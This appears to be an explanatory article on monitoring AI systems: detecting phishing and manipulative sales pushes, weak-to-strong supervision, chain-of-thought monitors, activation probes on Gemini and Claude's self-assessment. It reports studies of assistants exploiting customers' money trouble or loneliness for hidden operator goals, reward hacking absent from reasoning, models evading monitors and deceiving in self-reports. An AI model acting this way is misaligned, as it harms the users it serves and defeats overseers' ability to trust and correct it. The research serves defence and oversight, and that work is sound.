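A more useful number is the share of phishing emails that both get past the detector and get a click. If a detector misses 3% of phishing emails and recipients click on 54% of phishing emails overall, about 1.6% succeed, assuming the missed emails are as persuasive as the rest. They could be less persuasive if the writer had to remove the most effective parts to avoid detection, or more persuasive if the qualities that reassure readers also help emails avoid detection.

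A fair comparison would use the same emails and similar recipients for both measurements. It would include genuine emails on the same subjects, hold the false positive rate constant, and give the writer and the detector equal information and computing power. It would also let the writer revise after each detection.

Even then, the two percentages would be on different scales. One solution is to have people do both tasks under the same conditions and rank the model among them. A model that wrote more persuasive emails than 90% of the people but detected phishing better than only 60% would be stronger at writing, relative to people. Another solution is to pair many writers with many detectors and rate them by their wins, as Engels and colleagues did in their games.

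### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

A message can be manipulative without containing a false link or even a false statement. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service assistants whose operator had secretly told them to promote a particular option. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

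The researchers built their collection in four steps:

1. They gave a model an everyday decision with two options and asked it 20 times which it would recommend. They kept the decision only if the model clearly preferred one option.
2. They made the other option the operator's goal.
3. They added a sentence to the customer's message that disclosed distress, money trouble, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. A matching control message stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now."
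4. They collected replies with no goal, with an openly stated goal, and with variations such as an instruction to hide the goal.

This produced 619,600 replies from 15 models. Two other models then labeled whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it exploited the disclosure, meaning it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the sales goal. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or money trouble to promote the goal. Among the nine open models, the goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who said money was no issue. The study did not test whether real customers would follow the advice.

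Jiang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text classifier, to separate exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk. It was right 79% of the time when it read only the reply and 83% when it also read the customer's message. Much larger models without special training, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged at most 62%. Gemini 3.6 Flash pushed the openly stated goal in 88% of its own replies as an assistant, so it readily produced a kind of text it recognized poorly.

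That comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger models because they answered one brief question about the whole reply, while the models that supplied the labels scored each sentence separately. Where both human annotators agreed, those labels matched theirs 96% of the time, so general-purpose models can do the task with better instructions. The detector tests also left out replies that the two labeling models disagreed on, which probably removed many of the hard cases.

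### Changing only the disclosed sentence

Suppose a gym's assistant recommends the annual membership by saying "you'll always find someone to talk to here". This exploits the customer's loneliness if they have just written that they have nobody to talk to, but it is ordinary sales talk if they have mentioned plenty of friends and family.

Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of case by taking replies that pushed a goal and replacing the disclosed sentence in the customer's message with its opposite, leaving everything else unchanged. The two labeling models then judged each new pair of message and reply. The main test used 4,226 pairs in which the replacement had changed the label, so each reply appeared once as exploitative and once as not.

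| What the small classifier read | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message only | 59.8% | 59.1% |
| Assistant's reply only | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Both | 99.0% | 96.1% |

The 50.0% result follows from the design. Every reply appears in both the exploitative and the harmless group, so the total variation distance between the groups is zero, and no detector of any size could beat guessing from the reply alone. But a small classifier made few mistakes when it could also read the message. Anthropic's exchange classifier similarly uses context by reading an answer together with its prompt.

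However, the labeling models labeled only 40.0% of the original pairs and 14.3% of the altered ones as natural. If a customer says money is no issue and the assistant sympathizes with their tight budget, a classifier can detect the contradiction without recognizing manipulation. On altered pairs that seemed natural, the classifier had an AUROC of 97.8% and an accuracy of 93.7%, so contradictions probably don't explain most of its success. But it had also trained on pairs made this way, and real customer conversations aren't matched in pairs. On the ordinary test replies, its AUROC with both texts was 90.6%.

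### Unfamiliar customers and subtler manipulation

The detectors performed well on some kinds of unfamiliar material and poorly on others. The reference scores in this table differ because some tests left much less data for training.

| What was new to the detector | AUROC on familiar material | AUROC on new material |
|---|---|---|
| Subject area, such as travel or health | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Model family | 68.7% | 67.3% |
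| Wording of the disclosure | 88.4% | 82.2% |
| Kind of vulnerability | 84.0% | 73.0% |

Detection dropped most for a new kind of customer vulnerability, probably because assistants exploit each kind differently. They tended to tell customers short of money that an expense was really a saving, and to offer lonely customers someone to rely on. A detector that has seen one tactic may not recognize the other.

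Paraphrasing the replies lowered AUROC by only 1.3 points. Banning the most revealing phrases, such as "given your", lowered it by 3.2 points. The results are encouraging, but the paraphrasing model had no access to the detector's scores, so it was not an adaptive attacker.

The detector also missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of control customers. With the open models, it missed 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at people short of money but only 10% of those aimed at people who said money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathetic and exploitative replies share many words.

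False alarms would be a problem too. In a more realistic mix where 9.1% of replies were exploitative, the better of two detectors caught 67% of the exploitative replies, and 65% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.6%. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and the detector's catch rate and false positive rate stayed the same, about 16% of its flags would be correct.

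When the operator told the assistant to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, the open models pushed the goal in 26% of replies instead of 54%. The detector still recognized exploitation in those pushes, with an AUROC of about 89%. It was much harder to tell whether the operator had set a goal, since models sometimes push an option without one. A detector trained on replies with openly stated goals had an AUROC of 95% on that task, but only 61% when the open models hid the goal and 53% when closed models did. Two people who did the same task on 50 hidden-goal replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

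Unlike the 50.0% in the matched pairs, these low scores do not prove that the information was missing. A detector trained on hidden-goal replies reached 95.5%, but it may have learned to recognize the neutral style that the operator requested, because the replies without a goal came from assistants with no such instruction. If so, it might also flag replies from an honest company that asked its assistant to sound balanced.

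Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so an auditor could look them up instead of inferring them from the assistant's wording. An attacker cannot change a registered goal by rewriting the message, just as they cannot change the age of a web domain that way.

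## Monitoring a model more capable than the monitor

If an operator needs to monitor its most capable model, any separate monitor will be weaker than that model. Engels and colleagues used games to study this situation and estimated success rates of only 9% to 52% for an overseer 400 rating points behind. An operator can still have a weaker model supervise or read the stronger one, train a probe on the stronger model's activations, or ask the stronger model to assess its own conversations.

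These methods may face two adversaries. A user may trick a well-behaved model into giving harmful help, or the model itself may misbehave without mentioning it in anything it writes. Researchers have tested probes and self-assessment mostly against users, so good results there may not carry over to a model that deceives its operator.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

An operator could try to remove the capability gap by training the strong model as the monitor. But if weaker models or people label the training examples, some labels will be wrong. Sometimes the strong model still becomes more accurate than the supervisor that labeled its examples, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

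Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

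Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the same model trained on correct labels would be right 90% of the time. The strong model has recovered half of the 30-point gap between 60% and 90%. It is still wrong on 25% of examples, two and a half times as many as it would be with correct labels.

GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks after training on labels from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, using a method that let it favor its own confident answers over those labels. Models did much worse at judging which of two chat answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about a tenth of the gap between their supervisor's performance and their own when trained on correct labels.

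Later work helps explain when the method succeeds. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound for models that give numerical scores:

strong model's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − disagreement between the two

Error here is the average squared difference from the correct scores, and disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' scores. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the strong model's error is at most 0.06. The bound assumes, among other things, that the strong model can represent the correct scores and fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can. It guarantees an improvement only if some of the strong model's scores differ from its supervisor's, so a strong model that can copy every mistake may not improve at all.

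Training on honest mistakes differs from facing deliberate deception. If a weak supervisor mislabels 10% of emails at random, the strong model can't find a rule that predicts the mistakes, so the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is the correct one. But if a scammer has discovered that the supervisor passes every email that quotes an order number, the mistakes follow a simple rule, which the strong model can learn from the labels. Burns and colleagues similarly warned that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than the models in their experiments imitated a small supervisor's.

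A strong model may also get more reward by making errors on cases its supervisor can't judge correctly. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, gave strong models two conflicting goals during training, such as being helpful and being harmless. The models sometimes failed on cases that they could get right but their supervisor couldn't, which increased their reward on the other goal. This happened more as the capability gap grew, and adding a model of intermediate ability between the two helped only a little.

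### Reading the stronger model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a weaker model can read it. This seems like a good way to monitor a more capable model, because following reasoning is usually easier than producing it, but it works only if the misbehavior appears in the reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when training accidentally rewards the wrong behavior. They used three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and three tasks:

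- Answer within a word limit, when the reward goes to answers that exceed it.
- Score two chat answers that people rated as equally good, when the reward goes to favoring the one by Google's Gemini.
- Write a program that passes all its tests, when the reward goes to programs that pass some and fail others.

For each task, they also trained a control model with the correct reward. Both models received identical prompts, so the monitor could not detect the cheating from the prompt. The monitor saw the task and the reasoning but not the final answer, and had to decide whether the model was pursuing an aim other than the stated one.

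The researchers used two detection scores. The simpler one is the share of wrongly trained models' responses that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of control models' responses that it passes. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of all responses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other score measures whether the monitor flags the particular responses that cheat, with a correction for those that would have broken the rules anyway.

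The table gives the simpler score for the stronger of two monitors, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column shows the results after a change to the training that made models describe their reward.

| Task | Control models that cheat | Wrongly trained models that cheat | Detection score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.30–0.34 | 0.34–0.85 |
| Scoring answers | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 | 0.15–0.44 |
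| Programming | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 | 0.63–0.97 |
| Average | 5% | 87% | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the responses that cheated, and its average score was 0.17. A coin toss would score higher, but it would also flag half of the honest responses, which makes it far worse for an operator who expects little cheating.

Replacing GPT-4.1 mini, a much weaker monitor, with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the two scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.13 and 0.17, so GPT-4.1 mini must have averaged about 0.04 and 0.05. The stronger monitor therefore scored about three times as high, but it still performed poorly.

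The stronger monitor caught more cheating than the weaker one when the reasoning contained a clue. In some programming tasks, the model drafted its program while reasoning, and the stronger monitor could see that the draft was wrong. In others, the reasoning had shrunk to a phrase such as "Output code". When models scored chat answers, the stronger monitor caught no more cheating than the weaker one, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written each answer.

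On the word-limit task, the reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, yet the answers were up to three times that length. But when Yan and Hewitt gave this reasoning to the original model, which had never learned to cheat, that model exceeded the limit about as often as it did with reasoning that openly stated the wrong aim. The reasoning often listed many topics to cover, which led to long answers. The stronger monitor noticed some of these lists, and a more capable monitor might notice more.

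Nobody trained these models to hide anything. They learned to earn the reward without learning to write about it, so the low scores don't measure how well a weak monitor would handle a model that was trying to mislead it. A strong model's skill at evasion may make monitoring harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

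Making the reasoning more informative helped far more than making the monitor more capable. The researchers collected answers that had earned different rewards and asked a language model to guess what the reward favored. They kept the guess that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then trained the model again, including the guess in half of the prompts when the model generated responses but removing it when they trained the model on those responses. The model learned to state in its reasoning what the reward favored, even without being prompted to, and the share of cheating responses that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%.

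This method uses only information a developer has during training and doesn't require knowing in advance how the model cheats. It also caused some false alarms. The control models that scored chat answers now reasoned about giving answers equal scores regardless of quality. The monitor flagged this as suspicious, even though the researchers wanted it.

An operator should also check the answers directly. A word-counting program would catch every violation of the word limit. One biased score for a pair of chat answers looks like an ordinary opinion, but if a model prefers Gemini's answer in 20 out of 20 pairs that people rated equal, the odds against this being chance are about a million to one. A weak monitor can run such checks as well as a strong one, provided someone has thought of them.

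### Probes for Gemini

A probe avoids part of the problem because it uses the strong model's own processing of a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. The probes take activations from one layer in the middle of the model and classify only the user's input, not the model's answer.

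Cyberattacks are hard for a monitor to detect because requests for help with an attack resemble requests for help with defense, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. The researchers compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
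|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 13% | 21% | 34% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 55% | 27% | 42% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Older linear probe | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Older attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Selected new probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The older probes failed on long prompts because of how they combined token scores. The linear probe averages the scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens that each score 10 and 900,000 harmless ones that each score −1. The average is about −1, so the probe does not flag the prompt. An attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations, but so many harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones too.

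Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves this problem, but a single stray high score can then raise a false alarm. Three probes of this kind caught almost all the long attacks but also flagged 8% to 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe uses short averages, as Anthropic's does. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so in our example a run within the harmful passage would score 10.

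Kramár and colleagues could also have trained on long prompts. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens take up so much memory. Changing the probe design took fewer resources and made a big difference, far more than repeating the training from 100 random starting points and keeping the best result.

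No probe design reliably handled the other kinds of unfamiliar input. In multi-turn attacks, the harmful purpose becomes clear only over several messages, and the selected probe missed 26% of them, almost twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised, even though this simple attack rewrote each request without any feedback from the probe. The researchers had first tried an attacker that revised its prompts repeatedly, but it was not significantly better than the simple one. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

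The overall error rate partly obscures this because it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for Flash-Lite. The weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare. But flagging even 0.7% of ordinary prompts would produce about 7,000 false alarms per million, so the probe is more useful as a first stage than as the final classifier.

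In the combined system, the probe allows prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones in between to a language model. One combination had a lower overall error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave the best result, although the margins of error are wide. The two monitors make different mistakes, which is probably why they work well together. The probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, but Flash did much better on multi-turn attacks.

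The results also suggest that a more capable monitor is not always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks of every kind than the smaller Flash, but it raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions, so part of the difference may be how cautious each model is. The models gave only a verdict, so the researchers could not adjust their thresholds to match. But the smallest model, Flash-Lite, was clearly weak on long attacks, missing more than half of them.

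A probe that reads the strong model's activations still needs good labels. Cybersecurity experts labeled the short attacks in this study, and a probe can learn only the distinction its labels make. To catch a model that deceives its operator, developers would need examples of that model being deceptive and being honest, and they may not have recognized the deceptive ones. The probe could then learn a weak supervisor's mistakes.

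### Asking the model about its own conversation

A capable model has already processed everything a monitor would need to read, so an operator can prompt it for a verdict. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment includes a one-sentence reason and records whether the user may have wanted something harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it doesn't affect later answers.

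Having Claude assess its own conversations takes little extra computing because a language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a KV cache. A separate classifier would have to process a 20,000-token conversation from the beginning, while Claude only has to process the added instruction and write a short reply. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the assessments add less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model.

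Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model instructed to find misuse, so Zhang and colleagues measured Claude's agreement with another monitor rather than the share of all misuse it caught. The figures exclude harmful conversations that both missed, and the stronger classifier may have wrongly flagged some of the 22% that Claude did not flag.

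If misuse is rare, most flags will be false even at a false positive rate of 1%, but Anthropic doesn't act on single flags. According to ifeng.com (凤凰网), Anthropic groups flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team.

Grouping flags by account helps a lot when a user misuses the model repeatedly. Suppose the team reviews accounts with at least three flags among 20 conversations. If flags are independent, an innocent account reaches three about once in 1,000 days. If each harmful conversation also has a 78% chance of being flagged, an account with five harmful conversations among the 20 reaches three flags at least 92% of the time. In practice, false flags will not be independent, because a security researcher who triggers one will probably trigger many. Grouping may also miss a user who needs only one harmful answer, since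 that user may never trigger a second flag.

Anthropic partly addresses the security researcher's problem by letting an administrator add a note to the assessment instruction saying which system the user has permission to test. Claude then allows work on that system but still flags attacks on others.

### Why self-assessment improves with the model

If a separate monitor stays the same while the main model improves, the capability gap between them grows. Self-assessment has no such gap, because the model that understood the request well enough to answer it also judges it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the assessments therefore improve as the models do.

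凤凰网 reports a test of this on four models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of the violations and the largest caught 96%. This fits the argument in the forum post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful models should do it better. It also suggests that the smallest available model would be a poor monitor, at least with this method.

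Claude does not assess conversations against safety rules well without training. Anthropic first had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full rules and write example assessments. Anthropic then trained Claude on only the assessments, not the conversations before them, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful requests. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the format, verdicts, categories and priority scores in Claude's assessments.

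The method therefore still depends on a more capable supervisor. If Mythos Preview doesn't recognize some kind of misuse, its examples won't teach Claude to flag it. But Claude didn't need examples of every kind, since it still caught almost as many cyberattacks or cases of financial fraud when Anthropic removed all examples of that violation from the training data. The Gemini probes and the small classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained to detect exploitation did worse on some unfamiliar material, so general understanding seems to help with violations that the training data doesn't cover.

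Self-assessment has also found misuse that Anthropic's other monitors missed. 凤凰网 describes one customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment helped Anthropic stop a group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to automate scams.

### Can a misled model judge what misled it?

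A user who talks a model into giving harmful help may also have talked it into believing that the help was harmless. In self-assessment, the same model reviews the same text immediately afterward, so it could easily give harmful help and then fail to flag it. The attacker can also write the conversation with the later assessment in mind. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a small separate monitor may understand less, but it took no part in the conversation that persuaded the main model.

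One reply is that models often recognize a harmful request and answer it anyway. In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But*, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on a collection of unsafe prompts, many of them jailbreaks. The model identified 84% of them as unsafe when asked whether each was safe, but about half of its answers were unsafe when it was simply given the prompts.

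If both figures cover the same prompts, Mistral must have both recognized as unsafe and answered unsafely at least 34% of them, since 84% and 50% add up to 34 points more than 100%. That is at least two thirds of the prompts it answered unsafely. In those cases it had the understanding it needed to refuse, but nothing in its normal operation made it use that understanding.

*Prefix Probing* (2025) also found that models sometimes produce toxic answers to inputs they have judged harmful, and concluded that recognizing harm is not equivalent to refusing to help. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* calls the missing connection between the two "metacognitive coherence" and recommends adding a simple step to ask a model for its judgment. Likewise, Chen and colleagues found that models that had followed a prompt injection usually flagged the page when asked to classify it.

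This evidence supports asking the model, but it answers only part of the objection. Mistral judged each prompt separately, inside a classification instruction, and had not just answered it. When a model assesses its own conversation, the context also includes its earlier cooperation, which may make it more likely to judge the request acceptable. The 2% false positive rate is also optimistic, because Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured it on exam questions that hardly anyone would mistake for attacks.

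More direct evidence comes from Anthropic. When it used self-assessment to block answers immediately, the attackers' success rate fell from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Claude must have recognized some attacks that had already persuaded it to help, but most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still did. The article attributes the weak result to feedback, since attackers who saw a block could reword their requests and try again. The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure was due to this rewording and how much to Claude misjudging conversations that had misled it.

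Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background so that attackers receive no sign that Claude has flagged them and can't easily learn how to avoid the flag. The drawback is that the harmful answer has already reached the user by the time anyone reviews it. This is acceptable for finding a scam that runs for weeks, but much less so for a request where one answer is enough to do harm. The weapons classifiers described earlier, by contrast, can stop an answer partway through.

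O'Shei expects operators to keep both a model's self-assessment and fixed controls that its own reasoning can't override. For example, an office assistant could need a person's approval before sending money, regardless of its assessment of the conversation.

Independent controls matter even more if the model itself is the adversary. In self-assessments, Claude has reported taking actions its user had not authorized, which is encouraging because these reports reflect badly on the model. But as 凤凰网 notes, a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also lie in its assessments. Greater capability would then make the false assessments more convincing.

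An operator can check for unauthorized actions, at least, without relying on the agent's own account. The computer that runs the agent's commands logs them, and a much weaker model can compare that log with what the agent reported.
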